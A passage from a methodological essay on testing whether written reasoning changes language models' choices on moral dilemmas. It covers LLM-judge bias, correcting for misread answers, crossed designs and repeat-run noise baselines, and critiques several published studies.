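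Judges also differ in how lenient they are. Jo and colleagues had several models grade the same answers to trivia questions with the same grading prompt. Qwen3-32B's answers scored 3.1% when Qwen3-32B was the judge and 93.9% when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was. In a sample of 100 answers that a human also checked, the Qwen judge rejected 43 of the 51 correct ones. A result as extreme as 3.1% is easy to notice when the questions have known answers, but on a moral dilemma, readers could mistake a judge's equally strong bias towards one option for a finding about the model.

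In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, larger judge models were more accurate, up to around 10 billion parameters. On MMLU, Qwen3-0.6B was right about half the time, no better than chance, while Qwen3-14B was right 98.6% of the time. Letting the judge reason before its verdict did not improve accuracy. Training on a few relevant examples can help more than increasing the model's size. In a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model given no examples classified only 35% of opinion answers correctly, compared with 55% for simple text-matching. The same Mistral model reached 96% after training on 80 hand-labelled replies and 99% after training on 1,000.

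Replies in the two arms may also differ in style, which could bias an LLM judge. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had seven judges score answers from 1 to 10 and found that the scores shifted when only surface features changed, such as length, tone or a note saying which model had written the answer. These biases may be weaker when the judge is identifying which option a reply chose, because that is a narrower task than rating quality. They matter most for hedged replies, where the judge has to decide whether a leaning amounts to a choice, and where a reply's length or confidence could tip the decision.

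### Checking the readers against people

Researchers usually validate a reader by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a sample of replies. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, used 1,200 human labels to compare text-matching rules with LLM judges. The sample had 100 replies from each of three models on each of four tests. A person saw the question, the reply and the correct answer, and marked whether the reply matched the correct answer. The judges were three large open models that received the same information and could answer only true or false. The researchers averaged their verdicts.

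The table gives the percentage of replies that each reader marked correct on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column compares the rule with the human labels.

| Test | Model | Rule | Judges | Human | Correct answers the rule missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 88.67 | 89 | 5 of 89 |
| MMLU | Qwen3-32B | 79 | 84 | 85 | 6 of 85 |
| MMLU | Gemma 3 27B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 of 80 |
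| GSM8K | Llama 3.3 70B | 57 | 92.33 | 92 | 35 of 92 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-32B | 59 | 90 | 90 | 31 of 90 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B | 82 | 93 | 93 | 11 of 93 |

Gemma scored higher than Qwen on MMLU under the rule, but Qwen scored five points higher when the human reader read the answers. *EuroLLM-22B* attributes the difference largely to Gemma following the expected format more strictly. If two reasoning modes differed as much in formatting, the rule could produce a false gap of the same size.

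The report summarises agreement as a correlation, which is 100% when two readers always agree. The judges' correlation with the human labels was above 96% in all twelve combinations. The rule's correlation ranged from 34%, for Llama on GSM8K, to 100%, for Gemma on three of the tests. The rule's errors were all correct answers that it missed. A correlation does not show this directly, but 34% is exactly what results if the rule missed 35 of Llama's 92 correct answers and never accepted a wrong one, and the other rows in the table fit the same pattern.

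These labels are limited evidence about value studies. All the replies came from models with reasoning off, so the comparison leaves out replies produced with reasoning on, where extraction is hardest. The labels also record only whether an answer was correct. If the right answer was A and the judge misread a model's C as D, the human and the judge would both mark the reply wrong, and the misreading would count as agreement. A moral dilemma has no correct answer, so the judge has to identify which option the model chose.

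The audit in *LogicSkills* comes closer to that task because it checked whether the extracted answer was faithful to the reply, correct or not. GPT-4o extracted the answers, then checked 100 of the extractions against the replies and flagged five as inaccurate. A person read those five and ten of the others, and found one clear error and one ambiguous case. On this basis, *LogicSkills* puts extraction accuracy at 98–99%.

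That estimate depends on GPT-4o's ability to notice its own mistakes. The person read only 10 of the 95 replies that it had passed and found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%. In the one clear error, the model had revised part of its answer midway through the reply, and the extractor kept the earlier version. Reasoning could make this kind of error more common.

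Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had a much larger sample of 3,212 labels from eleven people, and their main LLM judge agreed with 97.5% of them. But a single agreement rate can mislead when one option dominates. If a model chooses B in 95% of replies, a judge that records B every time agrees with people 95% of the time and never detects a choice of A. A value study therefore needs the judge's accuracy for each option separately.

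### From misreadings to a false value shift

Let p be the true share of replies that choose A, and suppose that every reply chooses either A or B. Let a be the chance that the reader records a choice of A correctly, and b the chance that it records a choice of B correctly. The recorded share of A, q, has two parts, the A choices that the reader gets right and the B choices that it mistakes for A:

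q = a p + (1 − b)(1 − p).

Suppose that the model chooses A in 60% of replies in both arms. In the direct arm each reply is one letter and the reader makes no mistakes, so it records 60%. In the reasoning arm it reads 98% of the A choices correctly but only 80% of the B choices, perhaps because replies that choose B often discuss A first. The recorded share is then

q = 0.98 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.588 + 0.080 = 66.8%.

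Reasoning appears to have raised support for A by 6.8 points. Nothing is missing from either arm, and the reader classifies about 91% of answers correctly in the reasoning arm, which many researchers would consider acceptable. If the two accuracies were swapped, to 80% for A and 98% for B, the recorded share would be 48.8% and support for A would appear to fall by 11.2 points.

A reader that makes many mistakes can still give a nearly correct share if the mistakes balance. With 90% accuracy on both options, the recorded share is 58%, only 2 points too low, even though this reader is wrong slightly more often than the one that produced the 6.8-point error.

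If the researcher knows a and b, rearranging the formula recovers the true share:

p = (q + b − 1) / (a + b − 1).

In the example, this gives (0.668 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.468 / 0.78 = 0.60. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction fails when a + b = 1, because the reader is then equally likely to record A whichever option the model chose.

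By the same formula, if the reader is equally inaccurate in both arms, the recorded difference between them is the true difference multiplied by a + b − 1. With the accuracies above, a real shift of 15 points would appear as 11.7. Such misreading makes a real shift look smaller, but it can't create one between arms with the same true share.

To estimate a and b, someone has to label the choices in a sample of replies from each arm without seeing what the program recorded. The sample needs to be fairly large. Suppose the researcher labels 100 replies that choose A and 100 that choose B, finds that the program read 98% and 80% of them correctly, and applies the correction to 1,000 replies. If the corrected estimate of p is 60%, its margin of error is about 6 points. That is nearly as large as the error that the correction removes, and most of it comes from the small number of labelled replies.

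How the researcher selects the sample also matters. A natural shortcut is to check 100 replies that the program recorded as A and 100 that it recorded as B. In the example, about 88% of the recorded A's and 96% of the recorded B's would be right. These are not a and b, and putting them into the correction would give 75% instead of 60%. They can still give the right answer by a simpler route. The true share of A is 88% of the recorded A's plus the 4% of recorded B's that were really A's:

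0.668 × 0.88 + 0.332 × 0.036 = 0.60.

The two-option formula doesn't cover hedges and refusals. If the answer-reading method sometimes records these as choices, or discards replies that contain a choice, the researcher needs a larger table with the true categories as rows and the recorded ones as columns. The principle is the same, but the researcher must estimate more error rates, some of them from very few replies.

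Even without a and b, the overall misreading rate limits the error in the recorded share. Each misreading moves only one reply from one option to the other, so the recorded share can't be off by more than the share of replies misread. A false gap between two arms therefore can't exceed the sum of their misreading rates. If the 97.5% agreement in *BERT-as-a-Judge* held for moral dilemmas in both arms, misreading could explain a gap of at most 5 points.

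By that standard, some published effects are far too large to be reading errors. The share of cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol dealt with the low-risk person or animal first fell by more than 28 points. For misreading alone to produce that fall, the judges' misreading rates in the two arms would have to add up to more than 28%. Whether a reported shift of 3 or 4 points is real, however, could depend on how accurate the reader is in each arm.

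## Controls that separate a value shift from an artifact

A claimed value shift rests on four premises. Measuring the answer reader's accuracy in each arm checks only the last, that the recorded choice is the one the model gave, so the other three need their own controls. The difference between the arms also has to be larger than the difference between two runs of the same arm.

| Control | What it protects | What it cannot do |
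|---|---|---|
| Identical prompts in both arms | Same question in the same form | Make the prompt work the same way in both modes |
| Crossed design (each mode with each answer format) | Same question in the same form | Explain why a format changes the answers |
| Several neutral rewordings | Choice driven by content | Remove a bias that every wording shares |
| Both option orders | Choice driven by content | Remove a bias towards a word such as "yes" |
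| Counts of refusals, hedges and unreadable replies | Comparable missing answers | Recover the missing choices |
| Second extraction method and blind hand-coding | Correct recording | Catch a mistake that both readers make |
| Questions with an obvious answer | Correct recording, comparable missing answers | Reveal a bias that affects only close choices |
| Repeat runs of the same arm | Comparison with chance and drift | Catch an error that recurs in every run |

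### What each control leaves open

Using identical prompts is the easiest control, but the model may still receive different inputs. Huang found that turning on a fixed reasoning budget added exactly 29 input tokens to requests to Claude models, although the researcher's text was the same. Turning on reasoning can also change refusals even when the model hardly reasons. With reasoning off or at low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 rating questions about two veterinary dilemmas. With a budget of 8,000 tokens it refused none, although it used a median of only seven of those tokens across the study. Huang suggests that the extra input may explain the change in refusals.

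Researchers should use the same rewordings in both the reasoning and non-reasoning arms, and choose them before seeing any results. In the trolley study, some rewordings changed GPT-4o's answers about as much as switching to a reasoning model did. A rewording can also change the question, as when "Should I?" becomes "Is it permissible?", so different answers to two wordings do not always mean that one wording is biased.

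Presenting the options in both orders controls for position preference, within the limits of averaging described earlier, but not for a bias toward or against a particular word. At maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost lost its preference for whichever of "yes" and "no" came last, but its bias against the word "yes" stayed about the same. Huang found a subtler bias in GPT-5.6 Luna by asking models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. A consistent model should give the affirmative answer half the time across the two questions. With "yes" and "no" as the answers and reasoning off, Luna came close, at 46%. When neutral letters stood for yes and no, with both the letters and their order balanced, it gave the affirmative answer 71% of the time. Balancing had not removed this bias, but it shrank to a level compatible with zero when Huang rewrote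 the whole question instead of changing "approve" to "oppose".

Counts of refusals, hedges and unreadable replies are most useful when reported separately for each arm, question and option order. Readers can then calculate worst-case limits, which they can't do from a study's overall valid-answer rate.

A second extraction method should work differently from the first, since two similar text-matching rules will make similar mistakes. Huang had models state their decisions in their own words and gave 23,035 of these replies to LLM judges from two developers. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether the model had committed to a course of action, and the judges never recorded opposite choices. Such agreement rules out most random misreading but not errors the judges share, which is why hand-coding is needed. The person coding should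 see visible answers from both arms in shuffled order, without the reasoning notes or the recorded choice. Huang's hand check was blind, but it covered only hard cases and was done by one person.

An obvious-answer version of the clinic dilemma might have three available machines and offer a choice between treating all three patients and treating none. Both arms should choose treatment nearly every time. If only 85% of the reasoning arm's runs are recorded as choosing treatment, the likely cause is the answer format or the extraction rule. A perfect score is weaker evidence that the setup is sound, because a preference for one answer position has little effect on easy choices. Huang found the same pattern in yes/no bias, which was largest when a model was nearly tied between the options and vanished when it strongly favored one.

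### A crossed design with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher studying the clinic dilemma tells the model to reply with one letter in the direct arm and to state its choice in one sentence in the reasoning arm. The model chooses B, to treat the two patients, in 48% of direct replies and 66% of reasoning replies. The study reports that reasoning raised support for B by 18 points, but the answer format also changed. The researcher therefore runs the two missing combinations of format and reasoning mode, with 1,000 runs in each of the four cells. Assume that every reply is valid and the program reads each one correctly.

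| Answer format | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter | 48% | 52% | +4 |
| One sentence | 63% | 66% | +3 |
| Change with format | +15 | +14 | |

Averaging the two changes in each direction gives

effect of reasoning = ½[(52 − 48) + (66 − 63)] = 3.5 points

effect of format = ½[(63 − 48) + (66 − 52)] = 14.5 points.

The two effects add up to the original 18 points, about four-fifths of which come from format. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the effect of reasoning is only just distinguishable from zero. With 100 runs per cell, the margin would be about 10 points, too wide to detect the effect of reasoning.

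The free format in this example calls for a one-sentence answer to keep reasoning out of the direct arm. If it had called for an explanation before the choice, reasoning would have caused part of the 14.5 points. A researcher who wants explanations therefore needs a third format.

The average is misleading if reasoning affects the two formats very differently. Suppose the top row went from 48% to 62% while the bottom row stayed as it is. Reasoning would then add 14 points when the model answers with a letter and 3 when it writes a sentence, and the average of 8.5 would match neither effect. A change in what the model favours should appear in both formats. A rise only in the letter format suggests that reasoning weakened a preference for the letter A or the first position, which the researcher could test by running the letter format with the answer options in both orders.

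Crossing several controls multiplies the number of cells, but the cost is manageable. Two modes, two formats, two option orders and three wordings make 24 cells, or 2,400 calls per dilemma at 100 runs per cell. Madur puts the cost of a 3,000-call study at about $30, so 2,400 calls would cost about $24.

Research on models' moral judgements already uses crossed designs. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* crossed reply format (JSON or free-form) with whether the model had to keep to one ethical theory, and gave the same 100 scenarios to six models in all four conditions. It did not vary the reasoning mode, but Huang did, using 20 moral dilemmas, ten models in 23 reasoning settings and more than 200 ways of asking for a choice, with 1.35 million calls in total.

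One result from that study resembles the invented example. For each dilemma, Huang used 24 versions of a rating question, none with a yes/no answer, to estimate how strongly a model favoured the course with the better overall consequences, on a scale from −1 to 1. Claude Opus 5's ratings moved by only 0.06 between reasoning off and maximum reasoning. Its answers to the yes/no questions changed much more. Across the "approve" and "oppose" versions, where a consistent model answers yes half the time, it answered yes 34% of the time with reasoning off and 48% at maximum.

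That change alone would raise the yes rate by about 14 points on either version. A researcher who asked only whether the model approved of the consequence-based course would conclude that reasoning had made it more consequentialist, while one who asked only whether it opposed that course would conclude that reasoning had made it less so.

### Repeat runs as a noise baseline

A noise baseline is the difference that appears when nothing has changed. To get one, the researcher runs the direct arm twice and compares the two runs with the same measure used to compare the direct and reasoning arms. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a method for testing language models for particular uses, does not report an effect as an improvement if it is smaller than the spread between repeats.

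The baseline has to measure the same quantity as the claim. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an LLM judge on the same prompts and replies and found that the overall score moved by about one point, while the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. A claim that reasoning changed the verdict on 20% of dilemmas should therefore be compared with the 21.2% figure, and only a claim about the average with the one-point change.

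A baseline is still needed when the temperature is set to 0. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that rounding in the computer's arithmetic and unannounced model updates can still change the output. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature 0.

Noise also varies between models. Huang sent identical prompts to Claude models two to four weeks apart and got the same answer 97.5–98.8% of the time. For one GPT configuration, agreement was only 85.6% between runs days apart. If 10% of individual answers changed when reasoning was turned on, that would exceed the noise for those Claude models but not for that GPT configuration.

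Repeats made within an hour don't measure drift over days or weeks. GPT-4o's Yes rate on the trolley problem was steady within one session but had halved nine days later, so Himmelreich calls for measurements at more than one time. Huang found that how often a model reasons can also drift. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort reasoned in 59% of the repeated runs in June 2026 and in none of them in August, under the same model name. By August, one measure of its order bias had roughly halved, but its yes/no bias was the same to three decimal places, so a researcher who checked only the yes/no bias would have found no drift.

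Alternating between the arms protects against drift better than running one after the other, because any drift during alternation affects both arms. Huang recommends alternating the question forms in the same way, but admits collecting the study's own data one form at a time.

Verdicts on some dilemmas also vary much more across repeated runs than verdicts on others. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on 2,939 accounts of everyday conflicts and nearly 30,000 altered versions. It measured how much the verdicts on each unaltered account varied across runs 2 to 15, then counted how often an alteration changed the verdict from run 1. Without this split, a chance result in run 1 could make an account look both unstable and sensitive to changes. A comparison of reasoning modes could use the same split to check whether its changed verdicts come mainly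 from dilemmas that were already unstable.

More repeats reduce the noise in each answer but do not add dilemmas. Huang's 1.35 million calls support conclusions about at most 18 dilemmas in the main comparisons, and the study calculates its margins of error accordingly.

### Verdict changes in five models

Madur applied several of these controls. The May 2026 study gave five models 100 moral scenarios, three times with reasoning off or minimal and three times with it on. The prompt and model versions were the same in both arms. The prompt asked for a JSON reply with the verdict first and the reasons near the end, so a model with reasoning off had to give its verdict before explaining it.

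Madur took the majority verdict of the three runs in each arm and counted the scenarios where that verdict differed between arms. The models also chose one of six labels for the ethical theory behind each verdict, and the last column shows how often that label changed.

| Model | Reasoning tokens per call | Verdicts changed | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
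| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

DeepSeek and Qwen3.5 changed most and also reasoned most, but the comparison between models is weak. Claude's reasoning was only 33 tokens, a sentence or two, so its 1% change is poor evidence that reasoning doesn't affect its verdicts. The reasoning settings also differed between models. Gemini's baseline was "minimal" because its reasoning can't be turned off, while GPT-5.5 went from none to "medium".

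Madur excluded 37 of the 3,000 calls (1.2%) because they failed or returned unreadable JSON. That is too few to explain much overall, but the paper does not break the losses down by model and mode. If all 37 came from one model in one mode, they would be 12% of its 300 calls in that mode. Reading the verdict from a named field makes misreading unlikely. Each reply also states the verdict both in words and as a yes/no judgement, and comparing the two would be an easy second check. Madur does not report that comparison or a version with the answer options reversed.

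The study also contains material for a noise baseline. Within one arm, a model's three verdicts disagreed on between 0 and 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. That range looks close to the 1–9% of verdicts that changed with reasoning, but the two figures measure different things. Let p be the chance that a single run returns "permissible". Three runs disagree with probability

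3p(1 − p).

The majority of three is "permissible" with probability M = 3p² − 2p³, so two separate majorities differ with probability

2M(1 − M).

The probability that a scenario's majority answer changes by chance is at most two-thirds of the probability that its runs disagree. Even a model whose runs disagreed on 7 scenarios should therefore show only about 5 changed majorities by chance. The single changes for Claude and Gemini could easily be noise, and so could GPT-5.5's six. Qwen3.5's nine and DeepSeek's eight are above this baseline, but not far above it if those were the models with 7 unstable scenarios. If chance produced 5 changes on average, it would produce eight or more about one time in eight.

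Repeat runs may also be too mild a test for DeepSeek, Qwen3.5 and Gemini, which Madur ran at temperature 0. At that setting, a model that is nearly tied between two answers can give the same one three times, even if a trivial change in the input would reverse it. Madur's ten pairs of reworded scenarios allow a tougher comparison. Rewording changed 6 of 100 verdicts across the five models and both modes, and turning on reasoning changed 25 of 499. The two rates are similar, but the rewording rate is very uncertain because it comes from only ten pairs.

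Most of the changes were in scenarios where the models already disagreed with reasoning off. All five models had agreed on 79 scenarios, and only 4 of the 25 changes were among these. The other 21 changes were in the 21 disputed scenarios, where about 20% of the models' answers changed. On those scenarios, an average of 5.4 out of 10 pairs of models agreed without reasoning, compared with 6.7 with reasoning (p = 0.026). Madur treats this increase cautiously because it would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study.

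Madur chose the disputed scenarios because the models disagreed on them in the direct arm. Some of that disagreement was presumably chance, and chance disagreement tends to shrink on a second measurement whether or not the models reason. For the same reason, agreement on the 79 undisputed scenarios could only stay level or fall. A repeat of the direct arm would show how much of either change happens without reasoning.

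Two further findings look weaker against the baseline. Madur reports that reasoning changes a model's stated ethical theory more often than its verdict, but the stated theory also varied more than the verdict between repeat runs, changing on 4 to 22 scenarios. Madur also reports that, with reasoning, three models became more consistent when a scenario changed only a person's background, such as their age or nationality. Out of ten sets of scenarios per model, DeepSeek went from three inconsistent sets to one, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each went from two to one, so the finding depends on a net change of four sets.

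Madur's data support the limited conclusion that light reasoning leaves most of these models' verdicts unchanged and probably changes a few of DeepSeek's and Qwen3.5's on disputed questions. The number of changed verdicts does not show whether the changes favour any particular value.

### Value profiles in 106 models

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026) makes the stronger claim that written reasoning consistently shifts a model's values. The researchers gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, each in 625 invented situations. They converted the answers into scores from 0 to 1 on ten values from a standard theory in psychology, such as security and tradition. To test the effect of reasoning, they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

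The added sentence made the prompts in the two arms differ. The change is small, but the study has no condition that adds a sentence of similar length without asking for reasoning. It also does not compare built-in reasoning modes.

The scores use the probability that a model assigns to each point on a rating scale. The paper does not describe how the rating was located in step-by-step replies or whether results were averaged over several sets of reasoning, and it refers readers to its supplement and code for the scoring procedure. The analysis excludes people who answered "I don't know" to the survey, but the paper gives no rule for models that refuse or hedge and reports no valid-answer rates. The scores may therefore include questions that a model would have refused to answer. The paper also reports no test with the rating scale reversed.

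Both arms got the same survey questions, but the paper does not establish the other premises. It also has no baseline from repeated runs to compare the shift against. Such a baseline would help because, in the paper's opening experiment, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the items across five identical runs. The task was choosing an emoji for a message, which has a subjective element.

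Part of the reported consistency comes from how the study measures change. It places each model on a two-dimensional map of values and calculates the distance to the average human position, first with direct answers and then with reasoning. Its tables for the Qwen and Llama families report the absolute change in this distance, so any difference, even a random one, counts as a positive shift. With the signs restored, reasoning moved 35 of the 50 models closer to the human average and 15 further away.

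All 29 models that began more than 3.2 units from the human average moved closer to it, while 15 of the 21 that began nearer moved away. Reasoning could produce this pattern by drawing models towards a common position. Noise would produce it too, since an unusually high or low first measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. With so many questions per model, sampling error should be small, so any noise would more likely come from reducing ten values to two dimensions. Plotting two direct runs on the same map would distinguish these explanations.

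The average shifts in the ten value scores, which don't depend on the map, are small by the study's own standard. The largest is +0.056, for hedonism. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers count a shift as meaningful only if it is comparable to a typical difference between national populations, which is about 0.2 in their results. Larger shifts in individual models may have cancelled out in the average. But when the researchers tested their predictions on a second dataset, the two scores they expected reasoning to shift, both for a small Llama model, moved by only 0.048 and 0.024. *Do LLMs Have Values?* provides reasonable evidence that asking for reasoning changes survey scores slightly, but it does not establish that the models' values changed.

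### Controlled tests and ordinary use

Most people ask a chatbot about a dilemma once, in their own words and often with earlier messages in the conversation, while strict controls present it in two orders and require a single-letter answer. Someone who cares about the advice people receive could therefore object that these controls remove the behaviour of interest. If a reasoning model usually writes a full answer and a direct model a short one, the difference in format is part of what users get. In the invented example, users who moved from one-letter replies without reasoning to one-sentence replies with reasoning really would see support for B rise by 18 points.

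The objection is right that the 18 points measure the whole change users experience, but they don't isolate the effect of reasoning. A developer who turned on reasoning and kept the one-letter format would see a rise of 4 points. The crossed design provides both figures, whereas the original study could not have predicted the 4-point rise.

Some controls also bring a test closer to ordinary use. In Huang's free-text test, models stated a decision in their own words instead of choosing a lettered option or answering yes or no, and both judges found a clear choice in 97.5% of the replies. The median correlation between these choices and the answers to the separate rating questions was 0.87. Li and colleagues' study of small emergencies also used free replies.

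The objection is stronger when applied to the surrounding software. Researchers usually send the model a bare question, while people use products that add instructions. Huang found that Anthropic's command-line tool, in its default configuration, places 17,766 characters of software-engineering instructions before the user's question. The share of readable answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning differed by 41 points between data collected through a command-line tool and data collected directly. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 0.2 points. The collection dates also differed, so the software may not be the only cause, but a result from a bare question may not carry over to a product.

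Even a measure built from realistic questions may not predict what a model does on other tasks. An Alignment Forum post, *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, ranked models' values using 43,960 chat questions that each bring two values into conflict. The rankings predicted behaviour on a separate set of everyday tasks only some of the time.

To support a claim about ordinary use, a researcher can add a third format to the crossed design, with the product's own instructions, a question in a user's words and a free reply. Both reasoning modes would receive the same text, and the same blind readers would code the answers. If reasoning moves the choice in the same direction in this format as in the stricter ones, the shift is unlikely to come from the test's artificial setting. If the shift appears only in this format, the next step is to remove the product's instructions and run both modes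 again.
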